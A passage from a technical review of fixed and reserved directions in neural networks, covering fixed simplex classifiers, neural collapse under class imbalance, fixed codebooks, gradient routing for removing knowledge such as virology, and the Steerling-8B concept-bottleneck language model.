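Hoffer and colleagues took the scores for learned classifiers from earlier reports, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. In their own runs on CIFAR-10, the fixed classifier had a clearly higher training error but the same error on new images. They also suggest using a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. A program can generate it when needed, and multiplying by it requires only additions and sign changes.

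A less favourable comparison shows that orientation can matter during training. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, compared a learned classifier, a fixed simplex, and a simplex that they rotated at every step to lie as close as possible to the current class means. The fixed and rotating versions have the same angles throughout. These are median test accuracies over five runs, after 200 passes through the data:

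| Dataset and network | Learned | Fixed simplex | Rotating simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 51.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 67.5% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |

The fixed simplex did worse on three of these five tasks. On CIFAR-10 with VGG13, its accuracy ranged from 57% to 90.5% across runs with the same frozen directions. Its accuracy on the training images was also lower on all three, which points more to difficulty in training than to a limit on what the network could represent. One possible cause is that Markou and colleagues placed the fixed simplex along the first K coordinates. The classifier therefore ignored every other neuron in the last hidden layer, and training had to route all the information about the classes through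 those K neurons.

Fixing the orientation is useful when two networks must share a set of vectors, for example in an image search system whose network is later updated. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) notes that two networks can each reach a perfect simplex and still assign "dog" different directions.

### When some classes are rare

Neural collapse in its standard form needs balanced data. With a learned classifier and very unequal classes, the directions of the rare classes drift together and can merge, which researchers call minority collapse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, explain this with the gradient. Each training step moves wₖ by a multiple of

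Σ (1 − pₖ)h over the examples of class k, minus Σ pₖh over all other examples

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first sum pulls wₖ towards its own examples, and the second pushes it away from everyone else's. A class with 25 images among thousands gets a weak pull and a strong push. Two rare classes get nearly the same push, so they move in nearly the same direction.

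Frozen directions can't merge. Yang and colleagues prove that if the activations can take any values up to a certain length, the best ones line up with the fixed simplex however unequal the classes are. In practice, simply freezing the classifier had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, they varied the size of the smallest class relative to the largest:

| Smallest class relative to largest | Learned classifier | Fixed simplex |
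|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| 1% | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| 2% | 77.6% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 92.6% |

The fixed simplex helped at moderate imbalance but lost 6.4 points in the most extreme case, where it should have helped most. It also did worse in every unbalanced case when training used Mixup, a common method that blends pairs of images. The directions stayed apart, but the earlier layers were still trained on very few examples of the rare classes.

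Yang and colleagues got better results by also changing the loss to one that only pulls h towards the correct direction. Across four unbalanced datasets, this combination beat the ordinary method by an average of 2.0 points with one type of network and 1.1 with another. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, it led by 7.2 points after 90 passes through the data but only 0.4 after 180, so much of the benefit there was faster training. The new loss may have contributed as much as the fixed directions.

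Sezer tests the two properties of a simplex, equal lengths and equal angles, separately. The experiment uses frozen features and a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Rescaling the fitted class vectors to equal length raised accuracy on the rare classes from 7.2% to 39.2%, but forcing their angles to be equal usually made the classifier worse. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because their networks could adapt their features to the fixed angles, and frozen features can't change.

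A simplex is also hard to extend to new classes. Going from four classes to five changes the cosine between every two directions from −⅓ to −¼, and Sezer proves that at most one old direction can stay in place. A designer who expects 100 classes can avoid this by fixing a 100-class simplex at the start and leaving some directions unused.

### More classes than dimensions

K directions separated by equal angles of this kind need at least K − 1 dimensions. Face recognition networks often have far fewer dimensions than that. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) gives the example of 512 dimensions for more than 85,000 people.

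Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, describe the arrangement of class directions that replaces the simplex. Under certain conditions, training maximizes the smallest distance between any class direction and the region spanned by averages of the others. Some pairs of directions are closer than others in this arrangement, so it matters which class gets which direction. Jiang and colleagues found that training tends to put "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck", and that forcing a different assignment made the network worse. Assigning a fixed code to the classes at random therefore loses the benefit of placing similar classes close together.

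Hoffer and colleagues nevertheless saw no loss with 1,000 ImageNet classes in 512 or even 256 dimensions. Crowding may explain the difference. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions, is only about 0.05 for 1,000 directions in 256 dimensions, so an assignment doesn't have to put unrelated classes very close together. The bound is 0.30 for 100 classes in ten dimensions, as in one of Jiang and colleagues' main test networks.

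A fixed simplex can work even when classes are similar. On photographs of 200 bird species, Yang and colleagues' fixed simplex with the new loss beat a learned classifier by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The equal angles may help because they force the network to separate species that look alike.

### Words as classes

Language models have tens of thousands of classes, one per token, with very unequal frequencies and many related meanings. They also don't show full neural collapse. Abrahao grouped the late activations of 14 language models by the token that came next. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variation was between contexts with the same next token, whereas full collapse would make this share zero. The model still needs to distinguish these contexts because they make different alternatives likely.

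Even where collapse does occur, related classes may first pass through a different arrangement. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with labels such as "red circle" and "red square". Early in training, the activations grouped by shared colour and shape, although the labels didn't indicate that the red classes were related. With enough capacity and training time, the classes moved towards equal separation. The argument that a simplex can be fixed in advance because training would produce one anyway therefore applies only to the end of very long training, which a language model doesn't reach.

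Hoffer and colleagues' method worked less well on language. They replaced both the input and output tables of a small recurrent language model with fixed ones, which covered about 33,000 words in 512 dimensions. Random directions gave poor results. Frozen word2vec vectors did much better, with a perplexity of 81.2, but were still worse than learned tables, at 74.1. They suspect the vectors need to reflect which words are related.

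At the output, a component shared by related words would help much as it did with the furry animals, because the model could raise all their scores at once with little effect on unrelated words. But the experiment also froze the input table, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from the output.

Translation gives a more encouraging result. Tokarchuk and Niculae (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Target Embeddings for Continuous-Output Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to output a vector and then looked up the token with the nearest target vector. The loss is one minus the cosine between the output and the correct target. With this loss the targets have to be frozen, since training could otherwise make them all identical and reach a loss of zero. Tokarchuk and Niculae compared random targets with vectors from an ordinary translation model trained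 on the same data. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation:

| Target vectors | English to Turkish | Romanian to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 207,000 | 612,000 | 9.1 million |
| Pretrained, one candidate | 10.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Pretrained, five candidates | 10.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Random, five candidates | 8.9 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Mixed, five candidates | 10.4 | 29.5 | 32.0 |
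| Ordinary translation model | 12.3 | 31.7 | 33.1 |

Random targets did clearly worse than the pretrained version with little data, about as well with more, and better with the most. In German, they led by 2.6 points when both models kept five candidates (partial translations) while searching for the best translation, but by only 0.5 when the pretrained version kept one, which worked better for it.

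Random targets helped most with rare tokens, on which they beat even the ordinary model. Most rare tokens in the pretrained set had almost the same vector as another rare token, much as in minority collapse. Random vectors had a cosine of only about 0.4 with their nearest neighbours. The mixed targets, which combine 90% of the pretrained vector with 10% of a random one, kept related words close while separating the duplicates. If the pretrained and random vectors all have length one, mixing moves two identical pretrained vectors about 9° apart, which was evidently enough to help.

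The ordinary model, which learns its output directions, still had the highest BLEU score for every language pair. But it also uses a different loss, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of freezing. The experiment does show that a learned dictionary can be worse than a random one for rare items, even when it is better on average.

### Codebooks for images and speech

Models that generate images often work with discrete symbols instead of pixels. An encoder turns each part of the image into a vector, a quantizer replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those entries. The codebook is a dictionary with exactly one active entry for each vector.

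Training usually moves each codebook entry towards the encoder outputs assigned to it. An entry with no outputs assigned to it stays where it is while the outputs move elsewhere. As a result, a model with thousands of entries may use only a small share of them, a failure called codebook collapse. Common remedies include adding loss terms and moving unused entries near the encoder's outputs.

*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer et al., 2023) avoids the problem with a fixed grid. The encoder outputs a few numbers, a squashing function limits each to a fixed range, and the quantizer rounds each to one of a few levels. Four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 possible symbols. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training computes gradients as if rounding left the numbers unchanged. No entry can end up far from the encoder's outputs, because the grid covers the whole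 range they can reach.

In otherwise similar image models, the grid gave results close to those of a learned codebook. Learned entries had a slight advantage in small codebooks, but the grid did better in large ones, where much of the learned codebook went unused. Using a fixed grid reduces performance very little because the encoder and decoder are both deep and trainable. The encoder can learn to map useful groups of image patches to the same cell, so the cells don't have to move.

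The layout of a fixed codebook can affect how well it works. *Spherical Leech Quantization* (2025) uses the 196,560 shortest vectors of the Leech lattice, a highly regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions. Any two of these vectors are at least 60° apart. In an earlier fixed codebook, made of all sign patterns in 18 dimensions, the closest pairs are only 27° apart. The lattice codebook reconstructed images better and used 17.6 bits per symbol instead of 18. Because both codebooks are fixed, this comparison shows the effect of the choice of code, not the effect of freezing it.

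Speech models can freeze the quantizer's encoder as well as its codebook. In BEST-RQ, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2022, a fixed random matrix projects each short piece of audio to a few dimensions, and the nearest entry in a fixed random codebook becomes its label. The model receives speech with some parts hidden and learns to predict their labels. Researchers then fine-tune it to transcribe speech.

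The result was about as accurate as earlier methods with learned quantizers, and more accurate for models that transcribe speech as it arrives. The random labels are a poor basis for transcription, as expected of frozen random features, but the finished model uses them only as training targets, not as input. To predict them from the surrounding speech, the trainable layers have to learn which sounds usually follow which.

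## Reserving directions for named concepts

In a hidden layer, training can put the concept "French" on any direction of a fixed dictionary, so a designer who wants it in one known place has to add something to training. This could be a penalty that pulls labelled examples towards that place, a rule about which weights may learn from those examples, or a layer whose units must match human labels. If researchers know before training where a network will store its knowledge of viruses, they can monitor that place or delete it without searching for it first. But this works only if the place holds the whole concept and little else.

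### Anchoring red to the first axis

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, used a penalty to reserve a direction for the colour red. Their small autoencoder takes a colour x as amounts of red, green and blue, turns it into four numbers, scales these to a vector z of length one, and rebuilds the colour as y. The direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) is reserved for red. Training minimises

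‖x − y‖² + λ₁ · average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ + λ₂(1 − z · v)

The middle term is an average over all pairs of colours in a training batch, and it stops the colours from bunching together. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 to the average, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes almost nothing. The last term applies only to examples labelled "red". In the network described here, another penalty drew bright, saturated colours into the plane of the first two axes, where they formed a colour wheel.

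The labels were few and noisy. Pure red was labelled "red" only 8% of the time, and an orange with half as much green as red about 0.8% of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labelled "red", or about 0.09%. The supervision was less sparse than this percentage implies, because the examples were repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours. Pure red would have come up about 190 times and been labelled about 15 times.

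Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks and, from those with the best trade-offs, picked the one whose errors after an intervention were most closely confined to reddish colours. They first suppressed red by subtracting the part of z that lies along v:

z′ = z − (z · v)v

The error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 that an answer of middle grey would have given. The errors for lime, purple and cyan stayed at 0.00. Similarity to red explained 99% of the variation in error in the chosen network and 95% on average across the 60 networks.

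They then deleted the first axis permanently by setting every weight that writes to it or reads from it to zero. The error for red rose by 0.33, about what a random colour would give, but it also rose by 0.34 for cyan. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, and the network had evidently placed it near (−1, 0, 0, 0), so it depended on the same axis. The formula for suppression would also erase cyan, but the version defined in the appendix acts only on vectors that point towards red.

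### Keeping other concepts off the axis

The anchoring penalty applies only to examples labelled "red", so it did not constrain cyan. It fixes the direction of one feature and leaves the others free to overlap with that direction. In a larger network, most of the overlaps would be partial, but deleting v would still remove part of every feature that isn't perpendicular to it.

Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by adding two repulsion terms, z₁² and max(0, z₁), which penalise every example for using the first axis. These terms also push red off the axis, so they conflict with the anchor. The repulsion was therefore strong at first, to clear the axis, and the anchor became dominant around step 200 of 1,500. The main repulsion term fell almost to zero by step 750. With a fifth dimension and an extra hidden layer, deleting the axis raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan at zero. This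 was less reliable than suppression, since similarity to red explained only 86% of the variation in error on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. They found no constant penalty weights that worked well in any experiment.

Reserving an axis for one concept restricts the network because all other concepts must share the remaining d − 1 dimensions. Placing red on the first axis without excluding other concepts from it is only a relabelling. Reserving one axis takes up only 0.05% of a stream with 2,048 dimensions, but reserving an axis for every concept would rule out superposition.

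Language would also be much harder to label than colour. Fraser and Wielopolski propose labelling whole passages and applying a weak penalty to all their tokens, but they tested only colours.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the loss unchanged and instead control which weights learn from which data. During training, a network sends a gradient backwards through its layers to work out how each weight should change. Their method multiplies this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A layer with activations h and mask m passes on

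m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient. The output is therefore still h, but where the mask is 0, earlier weights learn nothing from the example.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 through every coordinate of the residual stream except coordinate 0. After training, they could steer the model towards California by adding a number to that coordinate. "California" had the output vector closest to the coordinate's axis of any token in the vocabulary. "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the closest, although the researchers had blocked gradients only for "California".

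*Gradient Routing* calls this effect absorption, which is unrelated to the problem of the same name in sparse autoencoders. The paper proposes that routing a few examples creates a feature that is also useful for related examples. Once this feature reduces the error on those examples, the network is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. This helps if the labels cover only part of a topic. It is a drawback for a designer who wants coordinate 0 to mean California and nothing else, because the mask doesn't stop other tokens from using that coordinate.

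Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the neurons handled much more than virology. They then trained the damaged model for 32 steps on ordinary text and 20 more on two virology documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology texts, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Excluding the routed tokens from the virology loss still left an increase of 0.17, so the damage extended beyond those 20 tokens.

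They also tested whether information stays in its assigned place. They trained an autoencoder for handwritten digits to encode 0–4 in the first 16 numbers of its code and 5–9 in the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced almost the same image each time. An autoencoder trained on only one group of digits can also rebuild the other quite well, so this separation was not automatic. The method combined routing with a penalty on the total magnitude of the numbers in the code.

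### Teaching the rest of the network to do without

A later version also trains the network to work without the reserved part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove Spanish from it afterwards. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. Stories labelled Spanish could update only the reserved weights and the token embeddings. The researchers switched off the reserved weights for a quarter of the English stories. All other stories updated the whole model as usual.

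When some Spanish stories had no label, deleting the reserved weights removed more Spanish than filtering out the labelled stories before training, although the model's English was somewhat worse. In models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the other weights as model size increased.

Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For a given loss on other subjects, their method removed more biology than filtering but needed about 6% more compute. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as after strict filtering, compared with only 13 million after an ordinary method of removing knowledge from a finished model. This slow relearning suggests that the rest of the model did not hold a nearly complete copy of the knowledge.

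Two papers from October 2026 apply the same idea to other parts of a network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* adds two small networks during reinforcement learning, one of them removable. When the training system detects unwanted behaviour, only the removable network learns from it, and its gradient is doubled to keep the total training pressure the same. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* sends hazardous knowledge to removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model and blocks general text from reaching them.

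These later methods reserve heads, neurons or experts. Training still determines the vectors those parts write to the residual stream, so the designer knows which weights to delete but not which direction in the stream will represent biology.

### Named units with learned directions

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, have a layer in the middle of the network in which each unit stands for a named concept. One loss trains these units to match human labels, and another trains the network to predict the right answer from the units.

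The main weakness of this design is leakage, where a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a "sports" unit has a strength of 0.98 for articles about men's sport and 0.96 for articles about women's sport. Both are nearly perfect by the usual measure, with losses of 0.02 and 0.04, but a later layer could infer gender from the difference. If gender helps to predict the answer, training may create this difference because it can reduce prediction error.

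The training objective can even require leakage. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-2 1,000 invented biographies, then trained a sparse autoencoder on it. They reserved six features for relations such as "birth city" and "employer", and left 100,000 features free. At layer 6, in the middle of the model, each type of question activated its own reserved feature. Adding the direction for a different relation made the model answer that relation's question instead in 85% of cases. At layer 0, the relations were still spread over several of the reserved features. One loss term penalised correlation between the reserved and free features, to keep the relations out of the free ones. But another trained a small network to predict the answer itself, such as the name of a university, using only the activation strengths of the six reserved features. The type of question alone isn't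 enough to predict the answer, so this term rewards the reserved features for also carrying information about the person.

### Steerling-8B

The largest concept bottleneck in a language model so far seems to be Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company made its list of concepts. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for passages of text, and software grouped them into 33,732 named concepts. An annotation model then labelled 1.2 trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, passage by passage.

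Steerling's main network has 32 layers and learns to fill in hidden tokens. Between its last layer and its output matrix, a concept module splits the final vector h into

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the named concepts, where kᵢ is the strength of concept i and Kᵢ is its direction. The second sum covers 101,196 concepts that the model discovers by itself, and the residual ε is what remains. The designers fixed the list of names in advance, but training sets all the directions. To save memory, the model builds every discovered direction Uⱼ from the same 256 learned vectors, so they all lie in a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream.

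The output matrix is linear, so the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. In one answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock, "Risk and Danger" contributed 0.017 and "Investing and Capital Markets" 0.011.

This accounting would be exact even if the directions were random, because ε is defined as the difference between h and the two sums. In ordinary use, the module passes on h unchanged, so it isn't a strict bottleneck like the ParityTransformer's. In a trial on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Guide Labs removed the residual so that everything had to pass through the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag stalled at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual, and the company kept the residual. During training, Steerling sometimes drops the residual at random, which discourages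 the model from relying on it.

### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs reports that adding the module shifts the model's scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. With the module, the exponent for how loss falls with compute went from −0.060 to −0.070 in ordinary language models, and from −0.053 to −0.072 in models like Steerling. The company attributes the steeper exponents to the smallest models, where the full concept list takes up as much as 89% of the parameters and makes their results unusually poor. If that is right, the exponents shouldn't be taken literally to mean that models with concepts would eventually overtake models without them.

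Applying the fits to Steerling also meant extrapolating to about 250 times the compute of the largest run in the comparison. The fitted curve predicted Steerling's loss fairly well (2.61 against an actual 2.72). This shows that the loss of concept models is predictable, but not that the concept module adds little to it. Measuring how much it adds at this size would require training an 8-billion-parameter model the same way without the module.

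Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, according to Guide Labs, the company that built it. This is higher than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but lower than LLaMA3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Guide Labs points out that the models it compared used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also differ in data and design, so the scores show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much, if at all, the module lowers performance.

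### Do the labels match what the directions do?

The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It compares this training to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

Guide Labs' paper answers the causal part of this objection in general terms. The concepts lie on the path to the output, so if kᵢ rises by 0.1 and the other terms stay the same, the score of a token with output vector w changes by exactly 0.1Kᵢ · w. This effect is real but limited, because ε would cancel it completely if the model recalculated the residual after the change. The module also comes after all 32 layers, so the model may already have computed the answer without using anything like the named concept. The sum explains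 how the final vector produces a token, but doesn't show how the model arrived at that vector.

Guide Labs treats the match between names and directions as a separate question, and acknowledges that leakage can undermine it. Its main defence is to replace the predicted concept strengths with the labels for part of the training. This prevents the language-modelling loss from training the model to pass on extra information through small differences in the predictions. In a small trial, the company compared reducing the share of replaced strengths to half with reducing it to zero. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that each direction promotes matched the concept's name. The average reached about 3.7 when half the strengths were still replaced, but stalled near 2.6 when none were. This is good evidence that names and directions can become mismatched when the model relies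 on its own predictions too early. Steerling kept using the labels until the final stage of training, and its score held at 3.77.

Other measurements test whether information stays in the right part of the sum. After the final stage, the named and discovered concepts together supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output, but this figure doesn't show how much came from the named concepts alone. A further penalty discourages correlation between the named and discovered parts. This correlation rose sharply late in the main training run. Guide Labs reduced it by 19% in the final stage, when it also added a penalty on correlation with the residual. But uncorrelated quantities can still share information. If a strength a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then a and a² have zero correlation, even though a determines a².

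Steering gave the clearest sign of a mismatch. After the model's main training run, Guide Labs added concept directions to its stream. For roughly a third of the concepts, the concept's own unit stayed near zero no matter how strongly Guide Labs added its direction. So the direction the model used to write such a concept did not make it detect the concept. Guide Labs then added short training phases that rewarded the units for responding to their own directions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the intended concept in steered text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the quality of the text rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before these phases, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality, so steering brought out the concept more strongly but produced much worse text.

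The separate decoder from the digit experiment suggests a more direct test of whether a concept stays within its reserved direction. Researchers could train a classifier to recognise each named concept from the discovered part and the residual alone. If it recognised "sports" almost as well as the "sports" unit does, switching off that unit would leave most of the information about sports in the model.
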